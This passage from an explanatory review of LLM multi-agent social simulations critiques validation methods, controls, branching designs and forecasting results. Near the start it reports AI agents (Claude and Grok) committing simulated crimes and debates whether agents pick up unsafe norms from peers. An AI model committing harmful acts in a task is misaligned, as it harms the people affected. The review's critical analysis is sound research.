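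The company goes further in its post, arguing that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their peers because Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town but not in their own. The paper's figures give this little support. The two Claude agents committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, and one agent committed all three. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one, a much larger change in the opposite direction. The paper attributes this decline to a "low-violation majority" around them, yet elsewhere it describes the Claude agents in the same town as living among a "high-violation majority". With only one run, almost any outcome can be explained afterwards. A better test would rotate the models among the ten characters over many runs and vary how many law-abiding neighbours each agent has.

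Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the topic. Fortune (2026) describes it as an enterprise AI startup, and Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* calls the simulation platform one of its products. The company's post ends by arguing that future autonomous systems need formally verified safety architectures. This interest is a good reason to want the results of every run, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. The researchers have released prompts and logs for the representative runs, so others can at least check those.

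### Recall posing as emergence

Simulated societies sometimes reproduce a famous result from social science. The backbone model's training data probably included descriptions of the result, so the agents may be acting out a theory that they recognise. The usual explanation is emergence, meaning that the pattern arose from the agents' interactions without anyone programming it.

Axelrod's model of cultural dissemination is an example. In *LLM Agents as Social Scientists*, Wang and colleagues gave their platform a question about how cultural interactions shape a society, and the platform designed and ran the experiment. It used the same grid of 100 agents with five cultural features as the team's earlier test of YuLan-OneSim. Over 100 rounds, the average similarity between pairs of agents rose from 0.20 to 0.24. Diversity fell from 1.0 to about 0.65, meaning that about 65 of the original 100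 distinct cultures remained. The share of neighbours who were alike in at least three of the five features rose from 12% to 50%. This again fits Axelrod's prediction.

Wang and colleagues emphasise that nobody gave the agents a social theory, and they attribute the pattern to the language model's reasoning. But the research question already stated that people interact more with culturally similar neighbours, and the platform turned this into a rule for who meets whom. That rule is half of Axelrod's model, and the other half is that neighbours who interact become more alike. Simple copying is enough to make them more alike, as it was for Axelrod's own agents, which had no language model. The platform's automatically written report later named Axelrod's theory, so the platform's model had evidently learned it. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents reasoned their way to the pattern,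 recalled it or merely copied their neighbours under a rule that makes the pattern likely.

A control that keeps the same meeting rule but replaces the LLM with mechanical copying would show what the LLM adds. Researchers could also change the rules so that the familiar theory no longer predicts the right outcome. If agents still produced Axelrod's pattern when they mostly met agents unlike themselves, the likely explanation would be that the LLM was recalling the theory.

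*The PIMMUR Principles* examines how often models recognise the purpose of an experiment. The name stands for six requirements: varied profiles, real interaction, memory, minimal control by the prompt, unawareness of the experiment's purpose, and realism. The September 2026 version covers 576 studies from 350 papers. The researchers gave the instructions from these studies to six recent models and asked what each experiment was about. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases. They identified the purpose about 84% of the time for strategic games such as the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 25% for open-ended agent societies, although there were only ten studies of such societies.

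An earlier review of 39 papers with older models found a recognition rate of 50.8%. The researchers conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable. That is plausible, but the two reviews covered different studies, so the newer experiments may have been easier to recognise. Also, a model that can guess an experiment's purpose when asked may not think about it during a simulation or change its behaviour because of it.

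The reproductions of five experiments provide more direct evidence.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Agents who believed the story fell from 56% to 33% |
| Social balance ("the enemy of my enemy is my friend") | Varied the profiles, hid the list of friends and enemies, and had agents infer it from discussion | Balanced groups fell from 61% to 34% |
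| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to repeat messages as accurately as possible | Messages lost their original meaning faster |
| Herd behaviour | Replaced a count of others' answers with a discussion | Agents switched to the majority's answer less often |
| Growth of a friendship network | Hid how many friends each agent had and let agents talk | A few agents still became far more popular than the rest |

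The paper's abstract states that reported phenomena "often vanish or reverse" under its principles. In these five cases, "shrink" would usually be more accurate. A third of agents still believed the fake news, and the network result held up. Rephrasing the fake-news prompts didn't remove the difference between the two versions, so the wording alone probably didn't cause it.

The social balance experiment is the clearest case of recall. When the design made the purpose obvious, agents cited the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory of balance as they decided whom to befriend. In the new version, an agent with two friends who were enemies typically noticed the conflict but stayed friends with both. When the researchers tested their changes separately, having agents interact made almost no difference, more varied profiles reduced the share of balanced groups by 14 percentage points, and hiding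 the purpose reduced it by 26. The herd experiment is harder to interpret because a discussion conveys the majority's view less clearly than an exact count. Agents may have conformed less because they knew less about what the others thought, rather than because they failed to recognise the experiment.

The audit also used LLMs to judge whether instructions steered the agents too much, and the LLMs flagged 50.6% of cases. This figure is less reliable because the LLMs agreed only moderately with human judges and often flagged personality traits that the human experts considered a normal part of a persona.

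### Switching evolution and interaction on and off

A frozen control is a run that holds one mechanism fixed to show whether it contributes to the change. If the mechanism is memory, for example, agents in the control keep the memories they started with. When two mechanisms may influence each other, the researcher needs to run all four combinations, with both mechanisms active, only the first active, only the second active, and both frozen.

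Suppose agents play a game in which they can cooperate, and the researcher wants to separate the effects of evolution from those of interaction. The program could switch interaction off by pairing each agent with moves recorded in an earlier run. The agent could still respond to a partner's moves but couldn't influence them. The table shows invented cooperation rates at the end of the runs.

| | Interaction off | Interaction on |
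|---|---|---|
| **Evolution off** | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| **Evolution on** | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Evolution alone raises cooperation by 0.15, and interaction alone raises it by 0.05. If the two effects simply added up, cooperation with both would be 0.60. It is 0.75, so 0.15 is due to their combination:

*combined effect* = 0.75 − 0.55 − 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.15

Perhaps agents learn to cooperate because their partners now remember and respond to what they did. The design can't confirm this explanation, but it shows that neither mechanism alone accounts for the whole rise. A researcher who had run only the two versions with interaction would have attributed a gain of 0.30 to evolution, twice its effect without interaction.

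Each of the four numbers should be an average over many runs. If individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the combined effect is

2 × 0.10 / √*n*

where *n* is the number of runs per combination. With 5 runs each, the 95% interval around 0.15 extends from about −0.03 to 0.33, so the effect could be zero. With 10 runs it extends from about 0.03 to 0.27. Narrowing it to plus or minus 0.05 would take about 62 runs per combination, or 248 in total. That is affordable for a short game with small models but not for most simulations of whole towns.

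Freezing an agent's memory also shortens its prompt, so the persona makes up a larger share of it. This could change behaviour even if the content of the memories were irrelevant. Filling the space with unrelated memories of similar length can control for this. For selection, the neutral control with random parents serves the same purpose. Repeating all four combinations with a second backbone model would show whether the result is specific to the first.

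### Branches from a shared history

A researcher who wants to know the effect of a single event can start two versions of a simulation from the same moment. SocioVerse2 is built for this. It keeps the population fixed and lets the environment change, according to two equations:

*B* = *f*(*P*, *E*)

*E*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*E*ₜ, *B*ₜ)

Here *P* is the population, *E* the environment and *B* the agents' behaviour. At each step, the program applies scheduled events, such as a news broadcast or a new train station, before the agents act, and it records every action. An agent's state is easy to restore because the program can rebuild the agent's eight-action memory from these records.

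Suppose a simulation of public opinion has run for eight steps, and a researcher wants to know what a media campaign at step 5 would have done.

1. The program creates two new runs with the original population and starting conditions.
2. For steps 1 to 4, it replays the recorded actions without calling the LLM, so both runs have exactly the same history.
3. At step 5, it adds the campaign to one run, the treatment branch. The other is the control branch.
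4. From then on, the LLM decides what the agents do in each branch, and the researcher compares the outcomes.

Replay removes all differences that arose before the campaign. It also saves money, since the first four steps need no new calls to the model. Zhang and colleagues go further and claim that any later difference between the branches "is attributable to" the intervention alone.

That would be true if the agents' decisions were deterministic, but they usually aren't. In several of the SocioVerse2 case studies, the LLM ran at a temperature of 0.7, so it chose its words partly at random. Two branches would then differ after step 4 even if neither had a campaign. Using the same random seed in both branches doesn't fully solve this, because the campaign changes the prompts, and the same random number can produce a different word from a different prompt. The difference in outcomes therefore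 includes both the effect of the campaign and chance variation in each branch.

Repeated branches can separate the campaign's effect from chance variation. Suppose support for a policy is 6 percentage points higher in the treatment branch, and branches with identical settings vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between two single branches then has a standard deviation of 5.7 points (4 × √2), so chance could easily produce a gap of 6. With 20 branches of each kind, the standard error of the average difference is only about 1.3 points, and a gap of 6 would be convincing. A third set of branches with an irrelevant broadcast of the same length would show whether the campaign's message mattered or any extra text would have had the same effect. Forking from several histories would also help, since a campaign that works in a divided population may do nothing in one that already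 agrees.

Repeated branches still show only what the campaign does to simulated people. In their discussion of limitations, Zhang and colleagues call the comparisons "simulation-internal contrasts" and say that claims about real effects need external validation. This is much more modest than the claim about attribution, and it better describes what branching can achieve.

### What SocioVerse2's forecasts showed

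Zhang and colleagues also used SocioVerse2 to estimate economic figures, which they could compare with official data. Each estimate came from a single run. To find out why the estimates were accurate, they removed parts of the model one at a time.

One of the simulated indices was the purchasing managers' index, in which a value above 50 indicates growth. To produce it, 300 simulated manufacturing firms answered a monthly survey about orders, production and employment. Over 32 months after the model's training data ended, the average error was 0.892 points, almost the same as the 0.894 from repeating the previous month's value. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 58.6% of the time, compared with 51.7% for a measure of market expectations. These percentages fit 17 and 15 correct predictions out of 29, and random guessing would get at least 17 right about 23% of the time.

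Zhang and colleagues nevertheless attribute the advantage to the simulated survey process. Their own tests on earlier data suggest that the simulation was accurate mainly because the index changes slowly, and that the firms' individual characteristics contributed little. Removing the mechanism that keeps a firm's reported level close to its previous one increased the error by 1.037 points, and removing the firms' memory increased it by 0.253. Removing the news or the differences between firms changed the error in predicted monthly changes by a few hundredths of a point at most.

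In another case, 600 simulated consumers bought cars in Germany, and the brands' monthly market shares differed from those in real registration data by 0.44 percentage points on average. But the researchers had adjusted the simulated shares using the same data, and they describe the result as a reconstruction, not a forecast. The small error is therefore little help in explaining why consumers switched brands.

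The consumer confidence case used an early version of ConsumerSim, a model of households. This version combined the households' answers with the previous month's official value. In tests on data from the United States, the average error was 1.36 index points with the full model, 2.53 without the official value, 3.35 without economic news and 3.48 without the household personas. The personas therefore seemed essential in this version, but removing similar descriptions of the households from the later version barely changed the error in the national index. The two versions differ in design and test period, so both results may be correct. Removing a part shows how much one particular model depends on it, and that dependence can change when developers revise the rest of the model.

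## Testing whether simulated change matches real change

Even if researchers know exactly why a simulated population changed, they still need to compare it with records of real change to tell whether real people change in the same way. Most published tests compare something else.

### Current practice

In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed how researchers test their simulations. They searched the Scopus database on 27 March 2025 and found 209 papers. They added others from reference lists and kept 35 in which several LLM agents interact to reproduce human social behaviour. These papers used five kinds of test.

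| Kind of test | Papers with this as a main test | Papers with this as an extra test |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement by experts, crowdworkers or LLMs | 12 | 2 |
| Resemblance to a well-known social pattern, such as echo chambers | 14 | 6 |
| Comparison with human data, such as posts or experimental results | 12 | 4 |
| Comparison with similar models | 2 | 5 |
| Internal consistency, such as stability when settings change | 1 | 3 |

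The main tests add up to 41 because some papers had more than one. In 22 papers the main test was subjective, and 15 of these had no other kind. Most studies relied on a single run.

Larooij and Törnberg judged the tests by three criteria: a test should address the mechanism or outcome that the model is meant to inform, it should use data from people or pre-registered experiments rather than just an impression of plausibility, and its results should hold over several runs. About half of the studies made some objective comparison with outside data, but even these rarely showed operational validity, often because they measured the wrong thing. For example, if a simulation is meant to show how a news feed's algorithm affects its users, testing what the agents share would be more useful than testing their writing style.

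One person classified all the papers, so we don't know how often a second reader would have agreed. The search is also old for such a fast-growing field. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,200 Google Scholar results for the first three months of 2026. The five categories also don't separate tests of a final state from tests of a trajectory, so the review can't show how many studies tested the trajectory.

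*Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that the field should consolidate rather than keep expanding. It proposes shared benchmarks, open data and reproducible evaluation protocols.

Li and Tao make more specific proposals. They want researchers to publish the rules of the simulated environment as files that others can inspect, along with logs of every run. They also propose three checks:

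- whether agents respond appropriately to incentives and constraints
- whether a change to one rule moves the outcome in a consistent direction
- whether conclusions survive new random seeds and reworded prompts

These checks would catch many of the faults that make a simulation hard to interpret. But a simulator could pass all three and its agents could still change at the wrong speed, because none of the checks requires data on how real people changed.

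### Why a snapshot is not enough

Suppose that half of a population supports a policy, and that researchers survey the same people six times. Between one survey and the next, each person keeps their view with probability *p* and switches sides otherwise. As many people switch in one direction as in the other, on average, so support stays at 50%. The correlation between a person's views *k* surveys apart is

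*correlation* = (2*p* − 1)^*k*

The table compares a population in which *p* is 0.9 with one in which it is 0.99.

| | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Support in every survey | 50% | 50% |
| Correlation between first and sixth survey | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| People with the same view in the first and sixth survey | 66% | 95% |
| People who never switched | 59% | 95% |
| What remains in the sixth survey of a 10-point rise in support at the first | 3.3 points | 9.0 points |

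Every snapshot of the first population matches every snapshot of the second, so a researcher who compared only the level of support would accept either as a model of the other. But the last row shows that after a campaign raises support to 60%, the effect mostly fades in one population and mostly lasts in the other.

Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues found a similar contrast in simulated social networks. Agents run on an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model changed their survey answers at a rate of 0.057, while agents run on versions fine-tuned on social media data did so at a rate of 0.210, almost four times as often. But overall agreement hardly changed in either case (by +0.004 and −0.055 respectively, where 1 is full agreement). The parallel is loose because the ordinary agents agreed almost completely from the start. The researchers had no human data on opinion change, and they warn that these figures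 can't show which version is more realistic.

Surveying 200 people twice should be enough to tell the two populations in the table apart, since about 20 should have switched in the first population and 2 in the second. A third survey still helps because people sometimes tick the wrong box or misread a question. If nobody ever changed their mind but 5% of answers in each survey were wrong, about 19 of the 200 would appear to have switched, almost the same as in the first population. Researchers can distinguish these errors from real switching only by comparing surveys further apart. Wrong answers keep the correlation between any two surveys at 0.81, while real switching lowers it from 0.80 between neighbouring surveys to 0.33 between the first and the sixth.

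### A test procedure

A test of simulated change could follow seven steps:

1. State the purpose of the simulation and the accuracy it needs.
2. Check the starting population before anything changes.
3. Choose records of real change that the backbone model has not seen.
4. Compare levels, individual switching, spread and timing.
5. Compare the simulation with a no-change forecast, a rule-based model and a frozen control.
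6. Repeat the runs with other random seeds, prompt wordings and backbone models.
7. Test again after each retraining or replacement of the backbone model.

The first three steps and the sixth have direct precedents. Researchers have made each comparison in the fourth and fifth, but the case for making them all together is inferred from the ways simulations go wrong. The seventh applies an old rule of simulation research to a new situation.

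#### Purpose and starting population

*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models* (Sen, Ahnert and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first step with a hypothetical simulation of a Reddit forum for vegans. The simulation's purpose is to estimate how a new moderation rule changes the toxicity of conversations. That purpose specifies the population, the intervention and the outcome. A claim about change also needs a time span and a tolerance. For the simulated job market, the purpose might be to predict, to within 2 percentage points, how far bookkeepers' salary demands fall over six months of unemployment.

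Sen and colleagues recommend testing whether agents have taken on their personas as well as checking the final result, since different individual behaviour can produce the same overall pattern. In their example, the researcher gives the agents a survey about veganism. Li and Tao warn that matching each trait of a population separately isn't enough. Suppose 30% of job seekers are over 55 and 30% have no savings. A program that assigns the two traits independently puts 9% of agents in both groups. If the real figure is 20%, the simulation has fewer than half as many older job seekers without savings as it should, even though the total for each trait is right.

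Many simulators announce a new policy in every agent's prompt, so all the agents know about it from the start. Real people find out at different times, and some never do. Li and Tao describe this as confusing the availability of information with awareness of it. In a test of timing, this mistake would make the simulated reaction start too early.

Researchers can also run a few rounds in which nothing happens, though there is less precedent for this check. Agents that often change their answers without a reason will add false change to every later result.

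#### Records the model has not seen

The three-wave survey that tested ConsumerSim's forecasts is a good precedent for the third step, because it took place after the model's training data ended. But this approach limits how long a trajectory researchers can test. If a model's training data end in June, a researcher in December has only six months of unseen history, too little to test a simulated year.

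One solution is to publish the simulation's forecasts now and wait. Another is to use an older model with downloadable weights. By the end of 2026, a model from 2024 can be tested on more than two years of events it hasn't seen, and nobody can change a saved copy. But the results may not apply to newer models.

Success with short experiments is no substitute for such records. *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, another ICML position paper, describes findings that GPT-4's simulated responses correlated strongly with the effects of hundreds of experimental treatments on people, including some from after the end of its training data. But it also describes simulated survey respondents failing tests of whether their answers remain stable over time. A model can therefore predict how people react to a message but fail to predict how long the reaction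 lasts.

The real trajectories should also cover the conditions in which people will use the simulation. *Validating language models as study participants*, a post on a statistics blog, criticises researchers who replicate some human results with an LLM and then argue that it can stand in for people across the whole field.

#### Four comparisons

Each of the four comparisons detects an error that the others can miss.

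| Comparison | Measure | Error it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Average in each survey | The population moves too far or in the wrong direction |
| Individual switching | Share of people who change, and correlations over short and long gaps | Agents are too stubborn or too changeable |
| Spread | Variance, and the share who hold each minority view | Agents become too alike |
| Timing | Delay before the change begins, and time until half of it has happened | The right change happens at the wrong speed |

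HiSim, a Twitter simulation covered in Larooij and Törnberg's review, came close to this for attitudes. Its developers compared simulated and real attitudes by their average, their standard deviation and the shape of their curve over time. They measured the shape by correlation and by dynamic time warping, a method that stretches or compresses the time axis until two curves fit as well as possible. Neither measure tracks individuals, and each can miss differences between the curves. Dynamic time warping can give a perfect score to a simulated population that changes twice as fast as the real one. Correlation ignores the size of a change, so a simulated 2% fall in salary demands can correlate perfectly with a real fall of 20%.

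To test timing, the researcher has to decide in advance how much real time a round represents, because otherwise almost any speed can be made to fit afterwards. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues derived this conversion from data. Real users in their dataset posted an average of 24.3 messages a month, so 2,500 messages among 1,024 agents correspond to about 75 hours.

#### Simpler rivals

A simulation can be accurate just because people change slowly. In the population where *p* is 0.99, predicting that everyone keeps their first view is right for 95% of people at the sixth survey. A simulator that is right for 90% therefore does worse than copying the first survey. This concern is practical, as SocioVerse2's forecasts of the purchasing managers' index were hardly more accurate than reusing the previous month's value.

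Comparing the LLM agents with a rule-based model shows whether the LLM adds anything. Zhang and colleagues ran classic models with the original rules and with LLM agents before they used SocioVerse2 for policy questions and forecasts. For opinion change, a suitable rule-based model could be very simple, with a single switching rate estimated from earlier surveys. If it predicts later surveys as well as the LLM agents do, the agents' memories and conversations haven't improved the forecast. Beating a poor rule-based model proves little, so the no-change forecast is needed as well.

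The frozen control, in which agents have fixed memories, is also a competing model. If it fits the real trajectory as well as the full simulation does, the fit is no evidence that the memory design is realistic.

#### Seeds, prompts and backbone models

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, show that the format of a persona can greatly affect how agents behave. Two agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with personas that described them as strategic. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was a paragraph of prose, but 23.0% of the time when it was a set of descriptive bullet points intended to have the same meaning. These are averages over 30 runs each, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Across three persona formats, the largest difference in cooperation was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5,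 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Sensitivity to prompts, which researchers first observed in older models, therefore persists in newer ones.

Interaction between agents can make the problem worse. The same change of format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points when two LLM agents played each other, but by an average of only 27 points against opponents that followed fixed rules. With DeepSeek, interaction reduced the effect. Testing single agents therefore can't establish how robust a whole simulation is. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers often make this kind of inference, using believable agents to justify a simulation of situations nobody has observed.

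In Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues' 595 runs, the choice of backbone model explained only 9% of the variation in how agreement changed, but that was more than any other single setting. A model that predicts real trajectories well may be useful for forecasting even if another model fails to predict them. But a claim that a social mechanism caused the change is much weaker if the result disappears with another model that should represent the same people.

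Cost is one reason researchers skip these repetitions. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a run with 100 agents and 100,000 calls would have cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025 and $100 with GPT-4.1. They put the cost of 1,000 runs with GPT-4.1 at $500,000, but at $100 per run the total is $100,000. A smaller test with 30 seeds, four models and two prompt wordings needs 240 runs, which would cost between $1,200 and $24,000 at these prices. That is expensive for a student project but not for a simulation meant to guide public policy.

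Real history happens only once, so a test should compare it with the whole range of simulated runs, not just their average. If that range is realistic, the real outcome should fall within the middle 80% of runs in about eight out of ten test cases. A simulator whose runs are all nearly identical will fail this test even if its average is roughly right.

#### After the model changes

Sargent's rule that validation starts again when a model changes applies to replacing a model as well as retraining it. A simulator that uses a company's model over the internet therefore needs a new test whenever the company replaces that model.

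Testing many versions of a simulator on the same real trajectories can make the best one look more accurate than it is. If a developer tests 20 equally accurate retrained versions and keeps the one that scores best, its score will be almost two standard deviations above the average by luck alone. Each round of selection also fits the simulator to the test data, as training would. The developer should therefore leave some of the real trajectories unused until they have chosen a final version.

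### The case against fixed tests

Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025), in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, object to judging simulated societies by fixed benchmarks. Real societies invent new norms, roles and institutions, while most simulations give agents predefined tasks and score them on narrow measures. Chen and colleagues want agents and environments to change each other without a fixed end point. They consider unpredictability desirable and want evaluations to reward unanticipated behaviour as well as expected outcomes.

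A fixed list of measures can miss something important. Simulated job seekers might form a union that negotiates for all of them, and a test that recorded only individual salary demands would show that pay rose but not why, so researchers should read the logs as well as the scores.

But surprise is a poor test of realism. A new institution may reflect something about people, or it may come from the model's default behavior or a phrase in the prompt. Chen and colleagues suggest treating failures such as hallucinations and memory problems as starting points for open-ended inquiry. This makes sense for research on LLM agents, but in a simulation of people, an invented memory is an error unless people misremember in a similar way.

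Researchers could also test open-ended change without predicting its exact course, by comparing how often simulated and real groups start new organisations, how long these last, and how much one group differs from another. Chen and colleagues call for better ways to measure diversity, resilience and long-term innovation. The remaining disagreement is mostly about purpose. They want to use simulations to imagine possible societies as well as reproduce existing ones, and an imagined society needs to match real data only when someone uses it to draw conclusions about real people.

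### What unvalidated runs can support

Even critics of LLM simulations see some use for runs that nobody has compared with real change. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, ask for the least evidence for exploratory work that suggests hypotheses, more for claims about why something happens, and the most for claims about policies. They say that exploratory results should still not depend on a single prompt, seed or model. Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, consider simulations ready for pilot and exploratory studies. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that simulations may be most productive in the early stages of developing a theory.

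In *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025) point out that safety training can make models avoid conflict and aggression, even where these would be realistic. An unvalidated exploratory run can therefore draw attention to a danger, but a hundred runs without riots are no evidence that a policy is safe. Taillandier and colleagues see more immediate value in using LLMs for interactive simulations and serious games (games meant to teach or inform), and are more doubtful about using them for explanation and prediction.

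Research on AI agents themselves needs no human baseline because the agents don't represent people. The donor game study, for example, examined how AI agents might cooperate once deployed. It still needs repeated runs and conditions that resemble the planned deployment.

| Use of an unvalidated run | Claim it can support | Claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Generating hypotheses | This could happen and is worth studying | This is likely, or an outcome that never appeared is unlikely |
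| Piloting a study with people | The procedure works well enough to try | People will show an effect of the same size |
| Teaching and games | The scenario gives players something useful to discuss | Real people would respond to the players in the same way |
| Studying AI agents | These agents behave this way under these conditions | People, or agents with other models, would do the same |

*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) instead judges whether LLMs are suitable by what is being simulated. It considers them suitable for processes that depend on transmission, such as the spread of conventions and opinions. For cooperation, bargaining and other situations in which people could gain by acting against the group, it considers them suitable only if the agents have lasting stakes of their own. If the agents lack such stakes, it advises researchers to limit their claims to aggregate dynamics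 and acknowledge that they have not validated the individual mechanism.

The rule is a useful warning about the bookkeeper's salary negotiations, because a language model loses nothing when an employer says no. But the rule can't replace a test. Opinion dynamics are on its list of suitable subjects, yet the untrained agents in *DEBATE* converged much more strongly than people did. A claim about aggregate dynamics also needs its own evidence, since a simulation that gets individual behaviour wrong may get the total right in one period and wrong in the next.
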